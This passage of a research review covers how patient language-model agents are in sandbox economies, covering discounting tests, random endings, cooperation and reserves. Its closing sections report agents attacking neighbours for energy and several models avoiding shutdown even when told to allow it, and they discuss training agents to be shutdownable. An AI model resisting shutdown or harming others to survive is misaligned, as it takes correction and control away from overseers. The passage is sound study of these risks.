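All these medians and means are above the human benchmark, so the same models now look less patient than people. The averages also leave out every question on which the answer never switched between the sooner and the later payment. In one of these, Qwen3-4B chose $31 today over $620 in a week, after citing the risk of inflation at a lower offer in the same series.

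The models' reasoning did not always match their choices either. When Qwen3-4B played a heroin patient, its answer to one question changed as the later sum went from $924 to $925, although its reasoning favored taking the money now in both cases. Real heroin patients discount more steeply than other people, with a discount rate k of about 0.025. Qwen3-8B, given the same role and asked to reason first, chose to wait on 22 of the 27 original questions, and its reasoning was that patience would help its recovery. It even chose to wait 117 days for the same $54 it could have had at once.

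Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude that the models have no stable preference behind their answers. Their main finding, that language models discount the future several times less steeply than people do, therefore holds only for the questionnaire. The questionnaire is also a published test, so the models may have learned from their training data what a sensible answer looks like.

Ross and colleagues had found the opposite two years earlier. They offered nine models a choice between $1,000 after a delay of one month to 50 years and a smaller sum immediately. Only three, including GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, passed a basic consistency test, which required them to value money less the later it came and to prefer some money to none. All three discounted more steeply than people do.

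Newer models may really be more patient, but the studies also differ in their methods. Ross and colleagues used larger sums and far longer delays, and they varied the immediate payment instead of the later one. The size of the sums also affects the comparison with humans, because people discount large sums less steeply than small ones. A model that discounted all sums at the same rate could look more patient than people when the sums are small and less patient when they are large.

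A single discount rate would be misleading for many models. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models later payments of about $25, $55 or $85 after various delays. A model that discounts in the normal way should choose the later payment more often when the premium is larger and less often when the delay is longer. Most of the models, including several that reason at length before answering, did not show this pattern.

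The role assigned to a model can affect its choices more than the payments do. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models eight choices between a sum paid sooner and 20 cents paid in four weeks. The instructions sometimes told the model to be future-oriented or present-oriented. The test could measure discount factors from 0.62 to 0.95, and only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini moved across most of that range in the instructed direction. GPT-4o discounted the future more when told to focus on it. DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini also waited more readily in the role of a finance minister and less readily in a disaster, while Grok-3 and Gemma gave the same answer on every trial. A researcher could measure the same discount factor every time from a model like Grok-3 or Gemma without learning how patient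 it is.

### A test with deadlines

A patient agent also has to recognize when a later reward would come too late to count. Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested this by offering 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a sum of $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years. Most prompts stated a deadline by which the result had to count. When the deadline was one, two or five years away, only the $20,000 could arrive in time, so a coherent agent should take it however patient it is.

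Only the large commercial models passed. Claude, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 chose the earlier payment in 95 to 100% of cases. Qwen3-4B became more likely to choose the late payment as the deadline moved from six months to five years, which shows some sensitivity to time. But with a two-year deadline, it still chose the late payment in 82% of cases, even though the money would arrive eight years after the deadline. A related model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, chose the late payment about half the time because it nearly always picked whichever option came first in the prompt.

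The Claude models almost never chose the late payment when the deadline was under ten years, and almost always chose it at ten. Rios-Sialer and colleagues think the models were applying a crude rule that anything below ten years is short-term, rather than reasoning about the deadline. This is weak evidence for such a rule, because the late payment arrives after exactly ten years, so a model that reasoned perfectly would switch at the same point. The smaller Claude models do give their reading some support, since the order of the options easily swayed them at deadlines of 20 and 50 years, though it did not sway Claude Opus 4.7. Moving the late payment to four years would distinguish the two explanations, because a model that reasons about the deadline should then switch at four years, while a model with a fixed rule should still switch at ten.

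The prompts without a deadline are better evidence of patience. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the ten-year payment in 94% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 88%. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose it in 62%, but it did so every time the late payment came second in the prompt and only 23% of the time when it came first, so the overall figure is weak evidence of a moderate preference for waiting. Even the consistent choices only put an upper limit on a model's discount rate, because a model will prefer $100,000 in ten years to $20,000 in six months if it discounts by less than about 18% a year. GPT-5.4 was one of the few models to respond clearly to the size of the reward, waiting for $100,000 in 62.5% of cases and for $300,000 every time.

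### Changing a model's patience from the inside

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tried to alter patience directly in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. They found that the model's internal activity groups time horizons in order, from seconds to centuries, and that this detail narrows to a simple preference for sooner or later just before the model starts its reply. They then found a direction in that activity that separates short-term from long-term text, and pushed the activity along it while the model was running, a technique called steering.

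The strongest effect multiplied the odds of a long-term completion, relative to a short-term one, by about 3.4. In longer answers, the model shifted from immediate problems to strategy, and pushing the other way had the opposite effect. Pushing even harder reduced the quality of the text.

The evidence comes from one small model, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe it as suggestive. They did not test whether steering changes how much the model saves. A researcher could test this in a sandbox economy by running the same world with a more patient and a less patient version of the model. If savings did not change, the model's stated patience would probably have little to do with how it manages a stock of resources.

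### Advice to a user or the model's own planning

A language model that answers one of these questions has no bank account, has nothing to buy, and does not experience the 30-day wait. It may most naturally treat the question as a request for help with somebody's finances. The reasons in the Qwen models' answers, such as liquidity and immediate needs, come from personal finance.

Good financial advice also depends more on interest rates than on patience. Someone who can borrow at 5% a year should choose $110 next year over $100 today, even if they want to spend the money now, because they can borrow $100 and repay it with $5 to spare. A model that applies this reasoning will recommend waiting whenever the later payment is more than enough to repay such a loan. Its answers will imply a low discount rate, whatever weight it gives to later steps when it runs a business or plans its own project.

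Ross and colleagues found that GPT-4 behaved differently when advising people of various ages than when playing their roles. They tested this with risks and losses, not delays, so it is only indirect evidence about discounting. Mazyaki and colleagues found that the two models that followed instructions about time orientation also made future-oriented choices when told to act as an AI. This comes closer to measuring the models' own preferences, but it may simply reflect their assumptions about how an AI ought to behave.

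A researcher could get a better measure by putting the model in the toy economy, explaining the logarithmic rule and recording the share of its stock it spends at each step. If the model expects no end, a steady share of 5% implies a discount factor of 0.95, though a constant chance that the run will stop can also produce a steady share. An undiscounted agent that expects 20 more steps also begins at 5%, but it will be spending 10% ten steps later, so the researcher has to follow the share over time. If the researcher tells the model to maximise its undiscounted total, that instruction already specifies how patient to be, and the experiment measures only how well the model complies.

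## Random and unknown endings

A researcher can keep agents from planning around a last step by ending the run at random. After each step, a random draw decides whether another step follows. Backward induction then has no last step to start from. But an agent also has less reason to save, because the run may stop before it can use what it saved.

### Why a chance of ending acts like discounting

Write p for the continuation probability, the chance after each step that another step follows. If p is 0.9, the agent is sure of the present reward, has a 90% chance of reaching the next one and an 81% chance of reaching the one after that. An agent that maximises its expected total reward multiplies each reward by the chance of reaching it, which gives

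r(t+1) + p r(t+2) + p² r(t+3) + …

This is the discounted return with p in place of γ. If the agent also discounts, each further step of delay multiplies the reward by pγ. The expected number of steps, counting the present one, is 1/(1 − p), or ten for p = 0.9. This is the same formula as for the effective horizon, but here it gives the average length of real runs.

A constant p removes the end phase because getting through a step brings the agent no closer to the end. At step 50, an agent with p = 0.9 still expects ten more steps, including the current one, just as it did at step 1. The earlier machine costs 10 units and yields 2 in every later step. The agent can expect nine later steps, so the machine yields 18 units on average and is worth buying at any step.

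In 41% of cases, the run will stop before the machine has paid for itself. The accounts will then show an agent that invested just before the end. That would suggest poor planning or a taste for owning machines if the agent had known when the run would end, but it suggests neither when the ending is random. Leftover wealth is just as hard to interpret. With p = 0.9, an agent with the logarithmic rule keeps 90% of its stock at every step, so it always finishes with most of its stock unspent. A researcher using the spend-down test therefore needs separate runs with an announced end.

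### An unpredictable end can still come too soon

Suppose the toy economy has p = 0.9, so that it lasts ten steps on average, and the stock grows by 10% a step. Under the linear rule, a unit kept for one more step is worth 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99, slightly less than a unit spent now, so the agent spends all 100 units at step 1. With a known end at step 10, it would have saved for nine steps and then spent 235.8 units. With the random ending, only 39% of runs reach step 10, so that plan would yield an average of about 91 units, less than the 100 from spending at once.

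The agent with the logarithmic rule spends a tenth of its stock at every step. Under a known end at step 10, it would also spend a tenth at the first step, but would then increase the share as time passed. If the run reaches step 10, the agent still has 91 units, compared with 23.6 under the known end. Its stock still shrinks by 1% a step, so the random ending slows the decline but does not produce growth.

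The linear agent saves and the logarithmic agent's stock grows only if p(1 + g) is greater than 1, which means the expected length must exceed (1 + g)/g steps.

| Growth per step | p must be above | Expected length must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.667 | 3 steps |
| 10% | 0.909 | 11 steps |
| 3% | 0.971 | about 34 steps |
| 1% | 0.990 | 101 steps |

In a simulated town where savings grow by 1% a day, even perfectly patient agents would run down their savings if the simulation ended at random, after 50 days on average. For agents to keep saving, the ending has to be distant relative to the growth rate as well as unpredictable.

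Above the threshold, the linear rule again produces an agent that never spends. With p = 0.95, waiting always looks better than spending, but the run is certain to end eventually, leaving the agent with nothing. A plan to spend everything at step 100 yields about 7,800 units on average but nothing in 99.4% of runs. Few people would take that gamble over 100 units now.

### Uncertain lifetimes and attitudes to risk

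In 1965 the economist Menahem Yaari worked out how people should save if they do not know how long they will live. His *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* weights the enjoyment of each later year by the chance of being alive for it, so the risk of death works like extra impatience.

Yaari also showed that a person with no heirs to provide for can undo this effect by buying insurance in the form of an annuity. Money from buyers who die early goes to those who survive, and if the price is fair, this extra return exactly cancels the extra impatience.

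The toy economy could have a similar arrangement. Suppose many agents each face their own 10% chance of dropping out after every step, and those who drop out leave their stock to the rest. A survivor's savings then grow by about 22% a step instead of 10%. The logarithmic agent still spends a tenth of its stock each step, but its stock now grows by 10% a step instead of shrinking by 1%. This works only if agents drop out at different times, because no agent is left to receive the stock if the whole simulation stops at once.

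Equating p with γ also assumes that the agent cares only about its average total reward. In 2006 the economist Antoine Bommier objected to Yaari's model for making this assumption, which treats people as neutral towards the risk of a short life. In the machine example, with γ = 0.85 and no risk of an ending, the machine is worth 11.3 units, so the agent buys it. With p = 0.85 and no discounting, the machine is worth the same on average, but in 56% of cases the run stops before the agent gets its money back. An agent that minded losses one and a half times as much as it enjoyed gains would not buy it.

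An agent that dislikes this kind of risk will spend more in the early steps, so that a short run does not leave it with almost nothing. It will therefore look less patient than p alone implies. (The logarithmic rule does not capture this. It gives the agent a reason to spread spending over steps, but the agent still adds up its rewards and maximises the average total.)

Risk aversion seems to matter little in experiments on cooperation. Fréchette and Yuksel (2016), in *Infinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory*, note that it changes how likely another round must be for cooperation to be worthwhile, but they expect no practical effect at the levels of risk aversion usual in such experiments. They also cite a 2013 study by Katerina Sherstyuk and colleagues, who paid participants only for the last round of each match. Each round's chance of being the last is p times that of the round before,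 so this payment scheme gives the rounds the right relative weights without assuming risk neutrality. Participants behaved no differently under it. These findings may not extend to saving, where a short run can wipe out everything an agent has put aside.

### Four ways to set up the ending

Researchers who want an open-ended run can state a constant chance of stopping, fix the last step and hide it, pick the last step at random up to an announced maximum, or guarantee some number of steps before random stopping begins. These designs give agents different incentives even if the runs have the same average length.

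A stated, constant chance of continuing is the easiest rule to analyse, but run lengths vary widely. With p = 0.9, just over half of runs end within seven steps, and about one in eight lasts more than 20. Agents may also not fully believe the rule. Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, points out that people in a laboratory know the experiment cannot go on forever. Their real expectation combines the stated chance with a guess about when the experimenter will stop it.

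Hiding a fixed end from the agents keeps all runs the same length, but the researcher no longer knows when the agents expect the run to end. Dal Bó criticises earlier experiments for this reason, and adds that the participants also do not know what the others expect. Agents that play repeatedly can also learn the length by counting.

An announced maximum brings backward induction back. With n possible steps left, counting the present one, the chances of reaching them add up to

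1 + p + … + p^(n−1) = (1 − pⁿ)/(1 − p),

and the logarithmic agent spends one divided by this sum. With p = 0.9 and a maximum of 20 steps, it spends 11% of its stock at step 1, 15% at step 10, 21% at step 15 and everything at step 20. The end phase for the machine also returns, and the last good time to buy is step 12. Most runs never get that far, since only 28% continue past step 12.

A maximum length that few runs reach therefore has little effect on an agent that saves alone. Cooperation is more fragile, at least in theory, because it can unravel backward from the last possible round, however unlikely a run is to reach it.

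Guaranteeing a minimum number of rounds gives the researcher enough data from every run. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, guaranteed 200 rounds. Two copies of Qwen3.5-27B, a small open model, played each of five repeated games, including a prisoner's dilemma. After round 200 and every later round, the game continued with probability 0.75, which the players knew.

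Such players can expect 203 rounds at the start but only three more after round 200. In an economy, most of the end phase would return. The machine would make a profit on average only if the agent bought it by round 197, compared with round 194 if the run were certain to end at round 200. A saver with the linear rule and 10% growth would keep saving until round 200 and then spend everything, because a unit kept would be worth only 0.75 × 1.1 = 0.825.

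Kang scored rounds 190 to 200, all within the guaranteed stretch, so the scores do not show what the models did afterward. In one experiment, Kang gave the model a cooperative plan and told it to expect its opponent to follow the plan. When the model chose its moves directly, or only predicted the opponent's next move before choosing, it never followed the plan in the scored rounds of any game. When a procedure had it infer the opponent's strategy and simulate later rounds, it followed the plan at least 99.5% of the time. An unknown ending was evidently not enough to sustain cooperation in agents that did not consider later rounds.

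Kang describes a control that would isolate the effect of the random ending, in which the same games have a known last round, but the main results give no figures for it. It is therefore hard to tell whether the random ending had any effect. The games were guaranteed to last 200 rounds, and the models might have behaved the same way if every game had ended after round 200.

There is some evidence that people notice the change from guaranteed to uncertain rounds. Fréchette and Yuksel cite a 1993 experiment by Robert Feinberg and Thomas Husted, in which pairs of simulated firms colluded more during the guaranteed rounds than after the random ending began. To keep the incentives constant, an experimenter can multiply the rewards by p after each guaranteed round and stop reducing them when the random ending begins. This is practical for a few rounds but not for 200, because with p = 0.75, a point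 in round 21 would already be worth only 0.3% of a point in round 1.

Fréchette and Yuksel devised a better way to collect long runs, called block random termination. Participants play a block of, say, four rounds without knowing whether the match has already ended. At the end of the block they learn whether it ended and, if so, in which round, and any later rounds do not count. Since a choice matters only if the match is still going, a player should choose as if it were. In a sandbox economy, a researcher could use blocks of 100 steps and observe every agent for at least that long, while each agent still faces a constant chance that the current step is the last one that counts.

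### When the chance of ending is itself unknown

An agent may know that chance will end the run without knowing how high the chance is. It is easiest to treat time as continuous here. A hazard rate λ is the chance of ending per unit of time, and a run with a known, constant rate lasts until time t with probability e^(−λt). Suppose the agent does not know λ but believes that it follows an exponential distribution with mean k, so that low rates are more likely than high ones. Averaging over all possible rates gives the probability that the run lasts until t:

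∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt),

where the integral runs from zero to infinity. The biologist Peter Sozou published this derivation in 1998. The result is the same hyperbola that describes how people discount delayed payments, so an agent with no preference for early rewards could still appear to discount hyperbolically because it does not know how long it has.

Under this belief, the longer an agent has lasted, the longer it is likely to continue. Runs with a high hazard rate tend to stop early, so an agent that is still going should lower its estimate of the rate. After time t, its expected rate is k/(1 + kt). If k is 0.1 per step, the estimate falls from 0.1 at the start to 0.05 after ten steps and 0.01 after 90. An agent that has lasted 90 steps has an even chance of lasting at least another 100.

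Not knowing the hazard rate can make saving more attractive. In the toy economy, a unit saved for ten steps grows to 2.59. If the agent knows that the rate is 0.1, it has a 37% chance of still being there to spend those units, so they are worth 0.95 on average and the agent does better to spend now. If it knows only that the possible rates average 0.1, its chance of still being there is 50%, so the saved unit is worth 1.30 on average and the agent does better to save.

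This agent also sticks to its plans, unlike one that simply has a hyperbolic preference for earlier rewards. In the earlier example with k = 0.05 a day, both initially prefer $100 in 90 days to $50 in 60 days. On day 60, the agent with the hyperbolic preference takes the $50. The agent that was unsure about the hazard rate has lowered its estimate of that rate because it has survived for 60 days, so it now values the $100 at about $73 and waits for it.

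Under some beliefs about episode length, the end becomes more likely the longer the episode runs. An agent that considers every length from 1 to 100 steps equally likely expects a 1% chance of stopping after step 1, a 10% chance after step 91 if it gets that far, and a certain end after step 100. It therefore has less reason to save as the episode goes on. If a researcher hides the ending and finds that saving declines over time, this kind of belief may be the cause, even if the agent's attitude to wealth has not changed.

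### How likely another round must be for cooperation

A random ending can support cooperation, which a known ending tends to undo. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Suppose both players cooperate until somebody defects, and then defect for the rest of the match.

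A player who always cooperates can expect 3 points in every round, or 3/(1 − p) in total. Defecting now brings 5 points, followed by 1 point in each later round, or 5 + p/(1 − p). Cooperation is therefore at least as good if

3/(1 − p) ≥ 5 + p/(1 − p).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − p gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4p, so p must be at least 0.5. In general, the threshold is the gain from defecting against a cooperator (here 5 − 3) divided by the difference between the payoffs for defecting against a cooperator and for mutual defection (here 5 − 1).

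Reaching the threshold makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because always defecting is still an equilibrium. A player also has to trust the other one. Suppose the other player will either retaliate permanently after a defection or always defect. At p = 0.5, cooperating is worthwhile only for a player who is certain of facing the retaliator. The minimum probability of facing the retaliator that makes cooperating worthwhile falls to 50% at p = 0.6, 20% at p = 0.75 and about 6% at p = 0.9.

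Lending between agents has similar thresholds. Suppose a borrower turns each loan of 10 units into 15 by the next step, repays 12 and keeps 3, and can borrow again as long as it repays. If it defaults, it saves 12 units now but loses 3 in every later step, worth 3p/(1 − p) on average. It should repay if p is at least 0.8. The lender gets its 12 units only if the run continues, so it needs 12p to be more than 10, which means p must be above 0.83. At p = 0.75, lending would fail whether or not the agents wanted more resources, so the failure would not be evidence either way.

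A random ending does not help the two owners of the shared stock described earlier, because once one owner claims it, the other has nothing left to withhold in later rounds. The chance of an early end only makes waiting less attractive.

### How people respond to random endings

Dal Bó tested whether people cooperate because they might meet again or because the game is long. He recruited 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In some sessions, a participant publicly rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the match continued. In others, each match had a known length equal to the average length under the die. The table excludes the first three matches in each condition, because participants were still learning.

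| Average length | First round, random ending | First round, known end | Later round, random ending | Same round, known end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 9.2% | 10.3% | – | – |
| 2 rounds | 30.9% | 13.3% | 26.1% (round 2) | 6.9% |
| 4 rounds | 46.2% | 34.6% | 34.6% (round 4) | 10.6% |

People cooperated more under the random ending from the first round on, and the gap was wider in the round that the other group knew was the last. Overestimating the length of random matches cannot explain this, because when Dal Bó separately asked people to estimate that length, 92.7% gave the correct number or a lower one.

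He also used two sets of payoffs, one putting the threshold below p = 0.5 and the other above it. At p = 0.5, both players cooperated in 18.8% of rounds when the threshold was 0.45 and in 3.2% when it was 0.54. So people responded to fairly small differences in whether cooperation could benefit them, but even with the lower threshold they usually failed to cooperate with each other.

Practice does not always solve this problem. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011), participants played between 23 and 77 matches each. Cooperation fell to low levels when p was below the threshold, but it could also fail to develop among experienced players when p was above it.

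In an experiment with 192 students at New York University, Fréchette and Yuksel compared several kinds of ending. They set p or the discount factor to 0.75 for every kind, so in theory players always had nearly the same incentive to cooperate. The percentages below are for the first round of each match.

| Ending | Expected rounds | Cooperation, threshold 0.29 | Cooperation, threshold 0.86 |
|---|---|---|---|
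| Random after every round | 4 | 75% | 20% |
| Random, revealed in blocks of four | 4 that count | 61% | 18% |
| Four rounds with shrinking rewards, then random | 7 | 53% | 25% |
| Four rounds with shrinking rewards, then one final choice | 5 | 68% | 18% |

In the last version, the final choice stood in for the rest of an endless match. Each player picked either permanent retaliation or constant defection and received what the two players' strategies would have earned. Players cooperated less and less over the four rounds before the final choice, much as they do when they know which round is last. With experience, their final choice also stopped depending on how the match had begun. If both players had cooperated in the first round, cooperation in round five was only 3 percentage points more likely than if the partner had defected. In the three versions with a random ending, the difference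 was 62 points.

Even among those three, the version with the longest expected matches had the lowest first-round cooperation when the threshold was 0.29, though not when it was 0.86. People evidently treat a chance of stopping differently from a shrinking reward, although a player who maximises expected reward would treat them the same. The effect may be particular to this game, since *How Long is Forever in the Laboratory* (2021) compared three ways of running an endless economy with money and found similar behaviour in all of them.

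Under the ordinary random ending, each extra round in one match also made a player about 6 percentage points more likely to start the next match by cooperating, though this estimate is imprecise. Fréchette and Yuksel therefore reused the same random draws in the different versions of their experiment.

Players in these games have nothing to save. Anderhub, Güth and colleagues (2000) studied saving directly in *An Experimental Analysis of Intertemporal Allocation Behavior*. Participants divided their resources over an uncertain lifetime and received new information about how likely it was to end. Their reactions went in the right direction, which is encouraging for the theory but does not establish that they saved the right amount. Anderhub and colleagues also acknowledge that the changing probabilities made it hard to identify regular patterns in participants' behavior.

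Language models may respond more to the wording of the rule than to the chance of another round. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, repeated Dal Bó's experiment with six models from 2024 and early 2025. When p rose from 0.5 to 0.75, cooperation rose from 27% to 38% among the people in Dal Bó's experiment but stayed at about 38% among the models. A match with p = 0 always stops after one round, yet the models cooperated 33% of the time when the prompt stated the rule as a probability and 16% of the time when it simply specified one round. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accounted for much of this difference, cooperating every time under the first wording and 37.5% of the time under the second.

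### What to state, hide and vary

A researcher who wants to observe accumulation should state the rule for ending the run, including the value of p, and tell all the agents that the others know it too. Stating the average length in steps as well would help to check that they have understood. The researcher should choose p to suit the economy, making it high enough for savings to grow, for the available machines to pay for themselves and for loans to be worth repaying. In the toy economy, p = 0.98 gives an average of 50 steps, and the logarithmic agent's stock then grows by 7.8% a step.

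Most simulations also have a limited budget, so the researcher may need to cap the length of a run. With p = 0.99, fewer than 1% of runs would go beyond 500 steps, so telling a lone agent about a 500-step maximum would barely change how much it saves. If the researcher also wants to study lending or other cooperation, they could credit each agent in a run that reaches the limit with an estimate of what it would have earned afterwards, as partial-episode bootstrapping does in training.

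The researcher should hide the randomly drawn run lengths from the model, along with anything that might reveal them, such as a log file or a visible budget for the run. They can draw all the lengths in advance and use the same set for every model. Otherwise one model might appear to accumulate more only because its runs happened to last longer.

Varying p shows whether agents respond to the ending. An agent with the logarithmic rule spends a share of 1 − pγ, so its discount factor can be calculated from its spending. If it spends 14.5% of its stock when p is 0.9, pγ is 0.855 and γ is 0.95. It should then spend 9.75% when p is 0.95. If the share stays the same, the agent has probably ignored or disbelieved the stated chance of another step, and its savings are poor evidence of how it would behave with a longer future. Some runs should also have a known end, with the same average length as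 the random runs, as in Dal Bó's experiment, to show whether agents respond to the chance of another step or only to the number of steps they expect.

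## Endings that depend on what the agent holds

In most of the runs described so far, saving has had no effect on when the run ends. But a company that runs out of cash has to close, and an animal that runs out of food dies. In a simulation with rules like these, holding a reserve delays the end of the run. An agent that benefits from a longer run then has a reason to save, even if it has nothing to buy and leftover resources don't count toward its score.

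### How much safety a reserve buys

Suppose an agent's stock has no use except to keep the run going. At each step the stock rises by one unit with probability 0.55 or falls by one unit with probability 0.45, and the run ends if the stock reaches zero. Mathematicians call this the gambler's ruin problem.

Write h for the chance that the stock ever falls one unit below its present level. It may do so at once, with a probability of 0.45. Otherwise it first rises by one unit and then has to fall by two, one unit at a time, which has a probability of h². So

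h = 0.45 + 0.55h².

The equation has two solutions, 1 and 0.45/0.55, which is about 0.82. The smaller one applies here, because a stock that grows on average has some chance of never falling below its starting level. To run out from w units, the stock has to fall by one unit w times over, so the chance of eventual ruin is

(0.45/0.55)^w.

| Stock | Chance of eventual ruin | Reduction from one more unit (percentage points) |
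|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 14.9 |
| 5 | 37% | 6.7 |
| 10 | 13% | 2.4 |
| 20 | 1.8% | 0.3 |
| 30 | 0.2% | 0.04 |

Each extra unit removes about 18% of the remaining risk, so it adds less safety than the unit before it. Suppose that before the first step the agent can exchange units for 1 point each, and that avoiding ruin forever is worth 1,000 points. The agent should then keep 26 units and exchange the rest. If avoiding ruin were worth 10,000 points, it should keep 38. Making survival ten times as valuable adds only 12 units, so the motive to avoid ruin leads, by itself, to a limited reserve.

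An agent that keeps spending everything above a fixed limit will eventually be ruined by a long enough streak of losses, but this can take a very long time. A full reserve lasts about 250 steps on average with a limit of 10 units, about 2,800 with 20, and about 22,000 with 30. If the episode has a known end, the agent needs even less. With n steps left, n + 1 units remove the risk entirely, so the agent can spend down its reserve as the end approaches.

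The case for a limited reserve depends on income exceeding losses on average. If we swap the two probabilities, ruin is certain, and each unit delays it by ten steps on average, whether it is the first unit or the hundredth. An agent that wanted to last as long as possible would then always want more units.

If an agent's stock of resources levels off, the agent might therefore be keeping a safety reserve. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, a company closes if its cash falls below zero. They describe Claude Opus 4.8 as becoming more passive once it had built a cash cushion. That is consistent with wanting only a limited reserve, but cash was also the score in that test, so the agent had another reason to hold it.

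### Energy and death in a Sugarscape world

In Masumori and Ikegami's grid world, an agent's survival depends on its stock of energy. They based it on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation by Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell in which simple agents compete for resources. An agent gains 50 units of energy when it steps onto an energy source, which then disappears. New sources appear over time. Agents see only their immediate surroundings and remember only their last three steps. Depending on the experiment, they can also share energy, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy.

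In single-agent runs, GPT-4.1 collected nearly 3,000 units of energy in 200 steps. Moving at every step would have used only 400, at 2 units a move, so it gathered far more than it needed to survive the run. But the published prompt doesn't include the run length, and the agent gave up almost nothing by collecting more. A nearby source returned many times the energy used to reach it, and energy had no competing use because Masumori and Ikegami added reproduction only later.

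In runs of 1,000 steps with many agents, Masumori and Ikegami stopped reproduction whenever the population reached 60. GPT-4.1-mini agents mostly stayed put once they had plenty of energy and could no longer reproduce, as an agent with a sufficient reserve might. GPT-4o agents kept exploring.

Two further tests put survival at risk. In one, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no energy sources. An agent that stood still used 1 unit a step, so it could last about 20 steps, or up to twice as long if it killed its neighbour early. Masumori and Ikegami repeated this test with one extra sentence telling the model it was a player in a simulation game. In the other test, they told an agent to fetch treasure within 20 steps. The route was either safe or crossed a poison zone, and they warned the agent that stepping into the poison would soon kill it.

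| Model | Attacked | Attacked, "game" prompt | Shared energy | Shared energy, "game" prompt | Obeyed, poison route | Obeyed, safe route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% | 17% | 33% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% | 33% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
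| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 83% | 100% |

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that large models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked. Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests only six trials per model and condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials under the ordinary prompt and in one of six under the game prompt. If the extra sentence made no difference, a gap at least that large would still appear about 8% of the time.

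### A survival instinct or a response to the prompt

Besides the rule about dying at zero energy, Masumori and Ikegami gave their agents other hints that they should survive. The prompt stated that agents could "attack and kill" others for energy. At every step, each agent saw its energy, its descendants and its age, expressed as steps survived. A model trained on many stories and game manuals could easily infer that it was supposed to stay alive. Masumori and Ikegami found similar behaviour when they used milder words for attacking, but they left the rest of the survival theme unchanged in that test.

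The rules alone also gave agents a reason to stay alive. Nobody trained the models in this world or rewarded them for surviving, but a dead agent cannot explore, share or reproduce. An agent with any of these goals would need energy, even if survival was not itself a goal.

The effect of the game prompt is ambiguous. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o attacked less because it no longer took the threat seriously, which would mean that its earlier attacks reflected a genuine instinct. But the extra sentence may instead have changed what the model inferred the user wanted. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials under both prompts.

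The poison test is the best evidence for an instinct, because some agents disobeyed an instruction that put them in danger. But three models always obeyed, and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually did. The three that always obeyed advanced only 6.7 steps towards the treasure on average, compared with 12.7 to 14 on the safe route to the same place, so they may have died on the way. An agent that expected to die could have turned back because the task looked impossible.

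Experiments on shutdown have run into a similar problem. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for another problem would trigger a shutdown. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88 to 95% of cases. When the prompt told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

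A team at Google DeepMind then told three leading models exactly how to comply, and none resisted. The models also stopped resisting when the team explained that a more capable system would replace them after they were wiped. A model trying to preserve itself should have resisted more on hearing that. The result suggests that these models had put finishing the task ahead of an unclear request, although Grok 4's behaviour in the original study is harder to explain this way.

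A cleaner test in a sandbox economy would change only what energy does. Agents could collect the same units in two worlds, but running out would end the run in only one. Zhang and Shang ran a close version of this test, and transfers almost stopped once energy no longer affected what agents could do. Giving energy and death neutral names would also help. If agents then built reserves only where the units prolonged the run, they would be responding to the rules, though this would not show why they wanted the run to continue.

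### Training agents to be neutral about run length

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes removing an agent's interest in prolonging its run by training it to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length (POST). A trajectory is everything that happens in a run up to the agent's shutdown. Thornley says an agent prefers an option if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. A POST agent that likes coins would always take two coins over one in runs of equal length, but would choose at random between one coin in a short run and a thousand in a long one.

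In practice an agent can usually affect only the odds of a longer run. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, a POST agent ignores those odds and compares its options separately for each length. Suppose an agent has 100 units, each worth 1 point in a short run and 2 in a long one, and it can spend 10 units to raise the chance of a long run from 50% to 90%. An agent that maximises its expected score spends them, which raises its average score from 150 points to 171. A POST agent that meets those conditions keeps them, because spending them would leave it with 90 points instead of 100 if the run is short, and 180 instead of 200 if it is long.

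To train such agents, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, used small grids containing coins and a button that delays shutdown. The agent plays the same grid many times without remembering its earlier runs. In run number i, collecting a coin of value c earns

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

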